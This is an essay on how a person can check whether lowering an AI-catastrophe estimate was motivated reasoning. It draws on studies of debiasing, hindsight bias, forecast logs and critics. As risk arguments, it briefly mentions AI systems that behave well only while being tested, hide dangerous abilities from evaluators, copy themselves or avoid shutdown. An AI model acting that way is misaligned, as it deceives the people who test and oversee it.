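Training may help people reason better without a reminder each time. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) had business students in Paris play a video game in which they looked for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out confirmation bias and two other biases. After each level, the game showed players how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice problems. The session took about an hour and a half. Sellier and colleagues report that in earlier research by Morewedge and others (2015), playing the game once reduced all three biases, with effects up to three months later, and that a training video was less effective.

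The students also solved a business case in one of their courses, without being told that it was connected to the game. As heads of a racing team, they had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The potential winnings made racing look attractive, but comparing two graphs showed that the engine was almost certain to fail. Of the 108 students who hadn't yet had the training, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 instead of 2.07, but not significantly more against it. The effect showed no clear sign of fading among students who had played about six or seven weeks earlier.

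Students chose their own sessions instead of being randomly assigned to the two groups, and 22 of those in the untrained group had signed up but never came. The trained students also did better on a short reasoning test, although the difference between the groups' decisions remained when the researchers accounted for this. The researchers did not preregister the study. Most of the trained students still made the wrong decision.

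The training targeted confirmation bias. In the running case, that bias worked against lowering the estimate while it was still 40%, so better training might have made it easier for the person to move to 15%. Training could help more afterwards, once 15% had become the belief they wanted to protect. The trained students also had a smaller bias blind spot on a questionnaire, though they may only have become more modest. Sellier and colleagues think the game may have worked because of its feedback. If so, it would be hard to design a similar game for estimates of AI catastrophe, because nobody can tell players afterwards what the right answer was.

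### How much a flag or a pass is worth

A test flags a revision if the person's answer suggests that motive played a part; otherwise the revision passes. Nobody seems to have measured how often these five tests are right about changes of mind on AI risk, so the rates here are invented. Suppose a test flags 60% of motivated revisions and 30% of honest ones, and that half of all comforting revisions are motivated. Out of 200 comforting revisions, the test flags 60 of the 100 motivated ones and 30 of the 100 honest ones. A flagged revision therefore has a 67% chance of being motivated (60 of 90), and one that passes has a 36% chance (40 of 110).

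A pass makes it less likely that a wish influenced the estimate, but the chance is still more than one in three. A flag is far from proof, because one flag in three is a false alarm.

It is tempting to think that passing several tests would settle the matter. If the tests made their mistakes independently, it nearly would. But the same wish could spoil all the answers. Suppose that in a quarter of motivated revisions, the wish hides itself completely and the person passes every test. In the other three quarters, each test has an 80% chance of flagging the revision. Any one test will still flag 60% of motivated revisions overall, as before, but several passes are worth much less:

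| Tests passed, with no flags | Chance of motive if the tests err independently | Chance of motive if the wish hides completely in a quarter of motivated revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 16% | 43% |
| 4 | 10% | 51% |
| 5 | 6% | 60% |

In the last column, passing all five tests is a bad sign. An honest person has a 30% chance of a false alarm on each test, so they have only a 17% chance of passing all five. The people with perfect records are then mostly those who have fooled themselves completely. This assumes that honest people's false alarms are independent. They may not be, because an anxious person might suspect a motive on every test and a relaxed person on none. If false alarms cluster this way, a perfect record is less suspicious.

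The person in the case would probably get mixed results. They stopped reading when they felt better, which is a flag, and they would go back to 40% if someone refuted the essays, which is a pass. Using the rates above and assuming independent errors, one flag and one pass would put the chance that their reasoning was motivated at 53%, almost where it started.

### Whether a suspect mind can check itself

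A more basic problem with all five tests is that the person has to answer them with the mind whose reliability is in doubt. They can check one answer against another, but then they have to trust the second answer.

Ballantyne, citing an unpublished paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, compares this with flying a small plane at high altitude. Lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgment while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed. A pilot who knows this and calculates that she has enough fuel shouldn't be reassured when she rechecks the calculation and it still looks right. She needs something that altitude doesn't affect, such as an oxygen detector.

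Scientists learned about the effect partly by experimenting on themselves. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed air from it. During one experiment, people outside saw that the two men in the chamber had turned blue and could hardly stand, so they let air back in. The notes from the chamber include the barely legible complaint that "some bastard has turned tap". Haldane wrote that he had always felt sure he was sane at the time and realised only later that he couldn't have been.

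Ballantyne argues that people who know about the bias blind spot need a reason to think they have escaped it, and that this reason has to come from a method they can reasonably regard as unbiased. Introspection doesn't qualify, and neither does rereading the essays and finding them convincing again. He is also doubtful about exercises such as considering the opposite. He cites the psychologists Wilson and Brekke, who say that people can't correct a bias if they are unaware of the biasing process, unable to control it, mistaken about how it works, or not motivated enough to make the correction.

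Carter and McKenna take the worry further with an invented student, Diane, who believes on good evidence that global temperatures are rising. Then she reads the research on motivated reasoning and the unreliability of introspection. She now thinks she may have accepted the evidence because it suited her politics, and she has no way to rule this out. On some philosophical theories, this could make her belief unjustified, or mean that she can no longer truthfully claim to know it, even though she never engaged in motivated reasoning. Carter and McKenna don't insist on this conclusion, and they list several ways to resist it. But if they are right to worry, reading about motivated reasoning could create a problem for the honest reader who went to 15% because they had good grounds for trusting the essays.

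#### The reply from imperfect instruments

A test people give themselves can be unreliable and still useful, just as a bathroom scale that is often wrong by a few pounds can still help show whether someone has lost thirty. The test is useful if motivated people fail it more often than honest people do, which can happen even if the wish for relief distorts many of the answers.

The example with hidden wishes shows how many it would have to spoil. If the wish hides completely in a fraction h of motivated revisions, and the test flags 80% of the rest, the share of motivated revisions that it flags is

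0.8 × (1 − h)

If the wish hides completely in a quarter of motivated revisions, 60% of motivated revisions fail the test. If it hides completely in about 63% of them, only 30% fail, the same as for honest revisions, so the test can't tell the two apart. Above 63%, a pass is evidence of motive. The regress argument would therefore defeat the test if the wish hid this often, but the argument doesn't show that it does, and finding out would take experiments.

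Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues found correlations of 0.3 to 0.45 between reported and actual bias. This is some evidence that people's answers about their own biases are informative, at least for biases that don't come from wanting a conclusion to be true.

People also have more than one motive. In *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, May says he examined research on disgust very critically, partly to show his skill and undermine his intellectual opponents. He thinks a desire for knowledge can partly offset the worst forms of motivated reasoning. Someone who takes pride in catching their own mistakes may likewise have a reason to answer the tests honestly. Ballantyne hopes that wanting simply to consider how things are might help him notice his biases, though he adds that this may be wishful thinking. But in experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, paying people more to be accurate mostly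 didn't help.

A person doesn't have to estimate h by introspection. If they did, the regress argument would return, because a wish for relief could make them choose a low number. Researchers could instead assign motives to people, give them the tests, and count how often each group failed. The person could then look up the results, much as a patient can learn how accurate a medical test is without knowing whether they are ill.

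Ballantyne could accept most of this. He asks what would entitle someone to say they aren't biased, and a pass that lowers the chance of motive from 50% to 36% isn't enough. Diane's predicament is also less serious for someone who gives a probability. She wants to say she knows something, so a possibility she can't exclude may threaten that claim. Someone whose estimate is 15% can account for possible motive by changing the number.

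### What to do with the estimate

Going back to 40% would mean ignoring the essays completely, though it might seem cautious. That estimate is 13 points too high if the revision was motivated in the way the running case supposes, and 25 points too high if the revision was honest.

Carter and McKenna quote the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that people should revise their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Being unable to rule out a motive is a weak reason. A positive result on a test that flags motivated people twice as often as honest ones is a better reason, and it supports a limited correction.

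The size of the correction depends on how likely it is that the wish influenced the estimate, and by how much. If there is a 67% chance that the evidence warranted an estimate of 27% and a 33% chance that it warranted 15%, the best estimate is 23%. The table repeats the calculation for other test results and for smaller or larger effects of the wish. The last column covers the case where the essays provided no reason to lower the estimate and the wish caused the entire fall.

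| Result of one test | If a wish would have divided the odds by 1.2 | By 2.1 | By 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (36% chance of motive) | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| No test (50%) | 16% | 21% | 28% |
| Flag (67%) | 17% | 23% | 32% |

In the middle column, a pass and a flag differ by only four points. The assumed strength of the wish makes a larger difference, but the five tests measure very little of that, because they mostly check whether a wish was involved. Someone who doesn't know how strong the wish was could reasonably say that their estimate is around 20% and that they wouldn't be surprised if it should be closer to 30%.

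People can also overcorrect. In an experiment by Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), participants saw words related to a personality trait and later judged someone. They judged the person in line with the trait unless the researchers had reminded them of the first task. Reminded participants shifted their judgments the other way, apparently to correct for the task's influence. A reader who has just become suspicious of their own relief might do the same and go to 35%, then feel reassured about their honesty because the number is uncomfortable again.

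People should also apply the tests when their estimate goes up. Suppose good news lowers someone's estimate from 30% to 20%, and equally strong bad news later raises it by 10 points. If they distrust only the fall and reverse three points of it, they end up at 33%, even though the news cancelled out. Over several rounds, this caution about comforting revisions can raise the estimate to an alarming level that the evidence doesn't support.

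## Keeping a written record of estimates and reasons

To check the change, someone who has lowered their risk estimate from 40% to 15% needs to know the old number, the reasons they would have given for it, what they had read by then, and how frightened they were. People misremember all of these, often in ways that fit what they believe now. A dated note written at the time gives them a record that hasn't shifted with their opinion.

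### How people misremember their own forecasts

In February 1972, just before President Nixon visited China, two psychologists asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They also collected predictions about his trip to Moscow that May. Later, without warning, they asked the students to recall or reconstruct the probabilities they had given. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) reports that, for events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. For events they believed hadn't happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance.

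Fischhoff and Beyth fitted straight lines to the typical answers, which implied that students would remember a forecast of 40% as about 69% if they thought the event had happened, and as about 32% if they thought it hadn't. For events that students believed had happened, 67% of students showed this bias after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Students who had made no forecasts and only reconstructed what they would have said were biased to about the same degree. Writing down a forecast therefore gave little protection to people who didn't look at it again.

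Researchers call this hindsight bias, and the evidence for it depends on the method. In a related experiment from 1975, Fischhoff told people how a historical episode had ended and asked them to judge it as if they didn't know. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failed ones. But Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias with both methods in a single experiment. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards, the reverse of the usual result, yet they still remembered their expectations as closer to what happened than they had been. Training may not help much. In *Metacognitive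 training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their later performance than it had been, and training them to judge their own performance had no detectable effect on this error.

#### Memory after a change of mind

Nobody knows yet whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but even without a known outcome, the new opinion of the person in the case seems to be enough to distort their memory of the old one. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, recruited students who had clear views about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Seven to eleven weeks after stating their views, 128 students read a one-sided article of almost 2,000 words that either supported or opposed what they believed. They then reported their current belief and tried to recall the original one.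 Students who read an article against their view were more likely to change their minds, and students tended to recall their old belief as closer to their new one than it had been. How they processed and understood the article didn't account for this.

Wolfe and Williams also describe a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman, in which high-school students discussed using buses to integrate schools racially. In each group, someone secretly working for the researchers argued against the opinion the others shared. Students moved towards that person's position, then remembered their original opinion as closer to their new one than to what they had actually said. The psychologist Michael Ross later suggested that to recall a past attitude, people start from their present one and ask themselves whether that kind of attitude changes. If they assume it is stable, they recall too little change. On this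 theory, someone who believes they have had a great awakening could recall too much change.

In the running case, recalling too little change would hide the problem. Suppose the person later remembers their old estimate as 24%. Moving from 24% to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which is the strength of the evidence in the essays. The revision would then look honest even to someone who calculated it correctly, because the misremembered starting point would hide the extra factor of 2.1.

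Memories can also shift to suit how people feel. Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, surveyed 243 Americans a week before the 2024 presidential election and about a week after it. Trump voters remembered predicting a fairer election than they had, and Harris voters a less fair one. But Harris voters overestimated how optimistic they had been, and Trump voters underestimated how optimistic they had been. Boeltzig and colleagues suggest that this helped the losers explain their disappointment and made the win feel bigger to the winners. Such errors would be hard to correct for afterwards because they don't all run in the same direction.

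People may also misremember their own conduct. In five experiments reported in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, participants divided money with strangers and later tended to recall being more generous than they had been, even though they could earn money by remembering correctly. This happened mainly among those who had given less than they themselves considered fair. Similarly, someone who thinks a careful reader should look up the replies to an essay, but did not do so, might later remember looking at a few.

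Their memory of the fear is no more reliable. According to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, people often overestimate how strongly they felt past emotions, especially negative ones, and infer how they must have felt from how they see the events now. Someone who is now calm and puts the risk at 15% could remember the bad month as worse than it was, and so suspect themselves too much. They could also decide that the month wasn't so bad because the risk now seems small.

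These experiments show that people need help remembering what they used to believe, but they didn't test whether keeping a written record of estimates makes anyone less biased. Someone could remember an earlier estimate exactly and still let what they want to be true affect the new one.

### What to write and when

*Hindsight bias*, an online essay, gives the usual advice to write down predictions in advance. Along with the number, an entry for a catastrophe estimate should specify what counts as a catastrophe and by what date, since otherwise the person can change the question without noticing. It should list the reasons for the estimate and roughly how much each one matters, what the person has read since the last entry, and which pieces they saw but didn't open. It should also record their mood and sleep, and what would change the estimate and by how much.

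The person should make an entry on a fixed date each month, whether or not anything has changed, and another on the day something changes their mind. If they write only when they feel different, the log will consist mostly of turning points. They shouldn't edit old entries, but they can add a dated correction under one that was wrong.

Someone revising an estimate should settle on the new number before rereading the old one. *Information about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs* (Hart, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on gun control in which reminding people of their previous beliefs moderated their current ones. Someone who first sees their old estimate of 40% might stay too close to it, or feel that they ought to.

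The record should give the size of each change as well as the reason for it. A factor on the odds is better than percentage points, because factors can be multiplied together and checked against the total change. Small changes should be recorded in the same way. Five changes that each divide the odds by 1.3 take an estimate from 40% to 34%, 28%, 23%, 19% and 15%. None of these steps seems to need much explanation, but together they are as large as the whole revision in the running case.

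A log can even supply some of the information an outside observer lacks, such as how far the person trusted the essays' author before knowing the author's conclusion. Doubling that trust can be enough to make the person's estimate fall to 15% instead of 27%. If they had written down their earlier level of trust, they could compare it with the level their new estimate implies. A doubling would need a reason, and there might be a good one, since a well-argued essay is evidence that its author has good judgment. Without the log, though, the person is unlikely to notice that their trust has doubled.

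### Two entries from the running case

Suppose the person made these two entries a month apart. The numbers in the April reasons are the factors by which the person divided the odds of catastrophe.

| | 3 March | 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster by 2100 | 40% | 15% |
| Reasons | A. A system might behave well only while a company is testing it. B. Companies racing each other might not stop to fix a problem. C. Nobody knows how to make sure that a system more capable than people has the goals its makers intended. | D. Companies would notice dangerous behaviour in weak systems before building strong ones (2.15). E. Most past predictions of technological disaster were wrong (1.5). F. Many AI researchers aren't worried (1.17). |
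| Read since last entry | Three alarming essays, one reassuring essay, two replies | Five reassuring essays |
| Seen but not opened | Nothing | Replies to two of the five |
| Mood | Very anxious, sleeping about five hours | Much better, sleeping normally |
| What would change the number | Evidence that tests can catch a system hiding dangerous abilities would halve the odds. | (blank) |

To compare the entries, the person marks each March reason as answered, weakened or still standing. They then mark whether each new source suggested higher or lower risk, and check that the factors account for the change in the estimate. They do, since 2.15, 1.5 and 1.17 multiply to about 3.8. But none of the April reasons refutes A, B or C, and every new source was reassuring.

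Leaving the old reasons unrefuted isn't necessarily a mistake, because new evidence can outweigh an argument without refuting it. Someone who had fairly moved to 27% after reading the same essays would also have left A, B and C unrefuted. The one-sided reading is a separate fault and doesn't account for the missing twelve points.

The conflict between A and D is more revealing. If a system can behave well during a company's tests and badly otherwise, the company may not notice the danger in time. The person considered this a serious possibility in March, but in April they gave D a factor of 2.15 without mentioning it. If they reduce that factor to 1.4 to account for it, their estimate rises to 21%. This objection, which they found in their own March notes, recovers half of the missing twelve points. The other half was lost by overrating E and F, and the March notes contain nothing relevant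 to either.

#### An honest fall to 15%

Another reader might start from the same March page and also reach 15% by April, but with a very different second entry. In this invented example, an outside team has trained several systems to hide dangerous abilities, and a company's tests have caught nearly all of them. The reader wrote in March that this result would halve the odds, so they divide by 2. Two companies have also delayed products to fix safety problems, which weakens B, so the reader divides by 2.2. They then read a critic who argues that deliberately planted deception is easier to catch than deception that might arise on its own. They find this fairly convincing and multiply the odds by 1.15. Together, the three changes again divide the odds by about 3.8.

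This reader has named which of their old reasons weakened, and which events caused this. Before one of those events happened, they had decided how much it would matter. They also raised the estimate again in response to one source. They would have recorded any relief they felt, too.

A tidy entry should make us less suspicious of a revision, but it doesn't prove that the revision was free of motivated reasoning. A motivated person could still write one, and an honest person's entry could be much messier, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons that they can't divide into separate factors. For example, they may gradually learn that a writer they distrusted is usually right.

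### A public log of changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has published a log of this kind. It concerns when powerful AI will arrive instead of whether it will cause a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the entries show how uneven such reasons can be:

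| Forecaster and date of entry | Change in the 50% date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two tests of AI ability. |
| Lifland, mid-2024 | 2038 to 2035 | He forgets, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. |
| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | Mainly an argument by Lifland and a colleague, though recent events had probably shaped his intuitions first. |
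| Lifland, July 2025 | 2031 to 2033 | Partly corrections to the group's forecasting model. |

Lifland also writes that he forgets exactly why he had moved to 2038. He forecasts for a living, yet within about two years he had lost track of his reasons for two changes in a forecast he cared about. In an unusually candid entry, Kokotajlo gives the argument that convinced him and a guess about why he was ready to be convinced. Anyone keeping a private log could do the same by writing one line for the argument and another for whatever else might have moved them.

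The two forecasters assembled much of this history later, from old posts and answers on Metaculus, a forecasting website. They found no numbers from Kokotajlo for 2013 to 2017. For 2018, they found that he had given a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and they could only guess that he would have given a 50% chance by around 2070. The person at 15% who never kept a log can do something similar with old messages and browser history. They may not find "40%" anywhere, but they could learn what they were reading and how they described the danger to friends.

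Later entries come closer to the form described above. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's 50% date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also reduced his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to manage, from three years of work to one, because a new model had impressed him. Readers can check the doubling time against published measurements. The reduced task length is a judgment, so readers who suspect that excitement influenced the forecast can examine that change in particular.

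The August entry, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), warns that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose the numbers for their model. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen some of them before setting a few of his numbers. Kokotajlo gained some confidence because three forecasting methods gave him similar dates. However, he had estimated the inputs to all three himself, so a single hunch could have influenced them all.

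The same entry corrects earlier documents, which had implied that the forecasts allowed for possible slowdowns such as government intervention. In fact, some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. If people who publish their definitions can disagree about this without realising it, someone with a private estimate of "AI catastrophe" could easily mean extinction one month and something broader the next.

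### What a record cannot settle

An entry is good evidence of what number a person held and what they had read, but weaker evidence of why they held that number. Writing on the same day prevents forgetting, but a person can confabulate a reason on the spot, as participants did when they explained why they had picked photographs that they hadn't actually chosen. The April entry gives D as the main reason for the fall, but the person would have written the same thing if relief had made D seem strong.

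Writing down reasons also lets people rationalise. Someone who already wants to say 15% can choose factors until they multiply to 3.8, and the result will look like a calculation. It helps to choose all the factors before multiplying them, as the AI Futures forecasters tried to do, but with only three factors, most people can roughly guess the result in advance.

Writing a position down can make it harder to leave. Salmen and colleagues attribute hindsight bias partly to people's own answers consolidating over time, and writing out and rereading an answer may well strengthen this effect. When the person's estimate is 40%, this could keep them from drifting towards a more comfortable one. After April, it would make them hold on to 15%, which they would have spent six months of entries defending. The line about what would change the number offers some protection against this, provided the person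 fills it in. At 15%, they might write that a single well-documented case of a system deceiving its testers would double the odds, which would make such a case awkward to dismiss.

Vague entries are nearly useless. "Companies seem to be taking this more seriously" is compatible with almost any news, so the person could never mark it as answered. Selective entries are worse because they look complete. The line for unopened sources is meant to record replies the person did not read, but that is the line they would most like to leave empty. A browser history takes no effort to keep and gives a less flattering record of what they read.

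The person comparing the entries also wrote them, and may still want to stay at 15%. They could decide that D answers A, reasoning that companies will surely improve their tests. Setting a rule in advance can make this harder. For example, they could count a reason as answered only if they can name the evidence and explain in a sentence how it meets the objection, though they would still be the one judging whether the explanation was good enough.

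## Asking a critic

A critic can judge whether the reasons in the April entry answer those in the March one. The critic never felt the relief, has no earlier entries to defend, and has to go by what the person wrote and did. Whether that makes the critic more accurate depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

### What other people know about us

Most people expect to know themselves best. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can predict 25 everyday behaviours, such as watching television and arguing, in themselves and in people they know well. The residents expected self-predictions to be more accurate for every behaviour except laughing.

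Vazire and Mehl then had 79 students rate how often they did 20 such things compared with the average person, and had the students' friends, parents and romantic partners rate them too. For four days the students also wore a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes. The students' self-ratings had an average correlation of 0.26 with their recorded behaviour, and so did the combined ratings by people who knew them. The correlation for a single friend's ratings was only slightly lower, at 0.23.

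In an earlier study that Vazire and Mehl describe, people worked in groups on a management task and rated everyone's performance, including their own. Their ratings of their peers correlated at 0.84 with psychologists' ratings, but their self-ratings correlated at only 0.58. This study is closer to the running case because it concerned how well someone did on one occasion.

*Who Knows What About a Person* (Vazire, 2010) proposed that people judge their own hard-to-observe traits, such as anxiety, better than others do, but that others are better judges of very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence. In the study, 165 participants rated themselves and were rated by friends and strangers. *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) reports that they also took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave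 a filmed speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Participants judged their own anxiety more accurately than their friends did, but their friends judged their intelligence and creativity more accurately.

In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire writes that friends and family consistently rated participants more favorably than participants rated themselves. But the people they rated highest also tended to score highest on the tests. A friend's praise can therefore be too generous and still be informative, if the friend praises some people or some efforts more than others. The person at 15% would learn more from hearing "you were less careful than usual" than from hearing "you were careful".

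If these findings extend to a single change of mind, the person knows better than anyone how frightened they were in March. A friend might be a better judge of whether they read the essays fairly, because that question is more flattering or embarrassing to answer about oneself. But nobody in Vazire's studies judged a change of mind, and friends learn how intelligent someone is from years of examples. A friend may have noticed that the person used to send replies along with every alarming essay and then stopped. The friend can report that change, but can't judge the strength of an argument about AI without knowing something about AI.

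### One's own reasoning under another name

People judge the same decisions differently depending on who they think made them. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, asked participants to rate Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. Participants saw relevant details, such as star ratings, and an irrelevant one, such as a driver's photograph or a name suggesting that a host was white or Black. They then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and judged how much the irrelevant detail had influenced them. They saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own. They also saw more bias in their own ratings when the researchers falsely attributed these to an algorithm, so the difference can't have come from the ratings themselves.

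Morewedge (2024), in *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, gives more detail about the nine experiments. The effect remained when participants could earn a bonus by matching the judgment of someone else who had seen the same decisions. They thought star ratings had influenced the algorithm and themselves equally, so they weren't just more willing to see any influence in an algorithm. In the last experiment, participants were more likely to correct the ratings when they thought an algorithm had made them, and those ratings ended up less biased.

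This last result matters because seeing more bias isn't necessarily an improvement. Someone who suspected every decision would find all the biased ones but also accuse many fair ones. Here, the extra suspicion led to better ratings. However, a summary of many ratings can reveal a pattern, such as lower ratings for hosts with certain names, which isn't possible with a single fall from 40% to 15%.

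In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche and colleagues (2016) adapted the choice-blindness experiments to arguments. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers, then evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's. One of these was their own. Business Insider reports that among participants who didn't notice, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second. The share choosing the correct answer rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second.

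The improvement was much smaller than the number of rejections, so some people must have rejected their own argument without reaching the right answer. A strict critic can also reject a good argument. Another problem, raised by Discover magazine, is that the researchers excluded about half of all participants from the analysis because they noticed the trick. Those people had tended to do well on the logic problems. The rest may have been paying less attention, both to the problems and to their own answers.

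Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber think that reasoning works best when people argue with each other. In an article for ProSocial World (2018), they explain that members of a group often begin with weak arguments for their own views. The others accept the good arguments and reject the weak ones, which pushes everyone to find better ones. Someone who reads essays alone has nobody to test their arguments in this way.

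Trouche and colleagues expected people to judge an argument strictly if they both thought it was someone else's and disagreed with its conclusion. A critic who already believes the risk is low might therefore accept the reassuring essays as easily as the person did.

### When the critic has the same problem

A critic may also hope that 15% is right, because an AI catastrophe would probably harm the critic too. In the experiments with invented tests, observers had nothing to gain from anyone's score. Asking someone else therefore has a smaller advantage here than with most biases. The advantage depends on finding a critic who is calmer than the person was in March, or who has lived with a high estimate for so long that lowering it would bring little relief.

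Friends may want to comfort the person. A friend who watched them have a month of bad nights may be reluctant to say they had no good reason to feel better, and may sincerely overrate the essays because the essays helped.

Opponents are less likely to be kind, but they can be too quick to see bias. Like the students in Ehrlinger and colleagues' study of forecasts, a critic whose own estimate is 60% could call an estimate of 15% wishful just because it is so far from their own, before reading any of the reasons for it.

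Mercier and Sperber (2019) are more hopeful about how people judge the arguments themselves. They report a preliminary experiment in which people's evaluations of equally strong arguments did not seem to depend on whether they trusted the source. This suggests that people can judge an argument fairly even when they distrust the person making it. However, Taber and Lodge found that people were much more critical of arguments against their own side. Arguments about AI also often rely on the author's claims about how companies or systems behave, so readers have good reason to care who the author is.

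Critics from the person's own circle have probably read the same essays and may have the same blind spots. Asking more of them helps less than it seems to. If critics' errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two critics have the same correlation ρ, then averaging n critics changes the typical error by a factor of

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Averaging the judgments of five critics reduces the typical error to 45% of one critic's if their errors are independent, but only to 82% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Adding more critics with that correlation could not reduce it below 77%. When five friends from the same discussion group all approve of the revision, the person learns only a little more than they would from one friend.

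### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

A critic from outside the circle is more independent but may be harder to persuade. The best evidence comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it.

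The 22 participants formed two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, and two experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

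| | Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The two groups moved by similar amounts in odds, though the concerned group moved much further in percentage points. The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.33. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times as high at the end. Many participants also said that their changes weren't due to arguments made during the project.

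Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against some obvious explanations for the disagreement, such as participants not trying hard enough or not understanding each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Their short-term expectations didn't explain most of the disagreement either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views, and mostly chose ones that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

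Some of the disagreement was about timing. When the researchers asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly and were less willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be reasonable, since well-informed peers who change their minds may have seen good evidence. But people who consult only their peers may hear their own views repeated until the whole group changes its mind.

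The project recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show how a discussion between the person at 15% and a critic at 30% would go. Its forecasts are also more than three years old. Still, a general argument about whether AI is dangerous seems unlikely to help the person much. The two might argue for weeks without either changing their estimate, and even if the critic convinced the person that the risk is 35%, that wouldn't show that the person had misread the essays. The person would do better to ask the critic how far those particular essays should have moved a reader.

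### A critic who doesn't know the numbers

The person can ask this without revealing either estimate. They choose two critics who know something about AI, one who thinks the risk is high and one who thinks it is low, and commit to using both answers. Otherwise they could keep asking people until someone approved of 15%.

The person gives each critic the five essays, the April reasons (D, E and F), the March reasons (A, B and C), and the definition of catastrophe and its date, copied from the log. The critics need the March reasons because A, that a system might behave well only during tests, weakens D. The person leaves out their old and new estimates, the factors they assigned to the reasons, and everything about their mood and sleep.

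The person then asks each critic to imagine a reader who had considered A, B and C and put the risk at 50%, and to say what probability that reader should give after reading the essays. Using 50% hides the person's real starting point from the critic and makes the answer easy to convert. If the critic says 39%, the odds have fallen from 1 to 0.64, which is a division by 1.56. Dividing the odds at 40% by the same factor gives an estimate of 30%.

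Hiding the numbers keeps critics from anchoring on 15%. It also makes it harder for a friend to approve of the revision out of kindness, or for an opponent to react to how low the estimate is. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, a review of research on hiding information to prevent bias, reports that removing gendered language from clinical notes reduced gender bias in models that classify medical information, without making them less accurate. But the review also warns that blinding an algorithm to traits such as race or gender isn't straightforward. In the running case, the critics can tell from D, E and F that the estimate fell, but not how far.

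Suppose the two critics give these answers:

| | A reader at 50% should move to | Essays divide the odds by | From 40%, this gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic who thinks the risk is high | 39% | 1.56 | 30% |
| Critic who thinks the risk is low | 32% | 2.11 | 24% |
| Average of the two factors | 36% | 1.81 | 27% |
| The person in the case | 21% | 3.78 | 15% |

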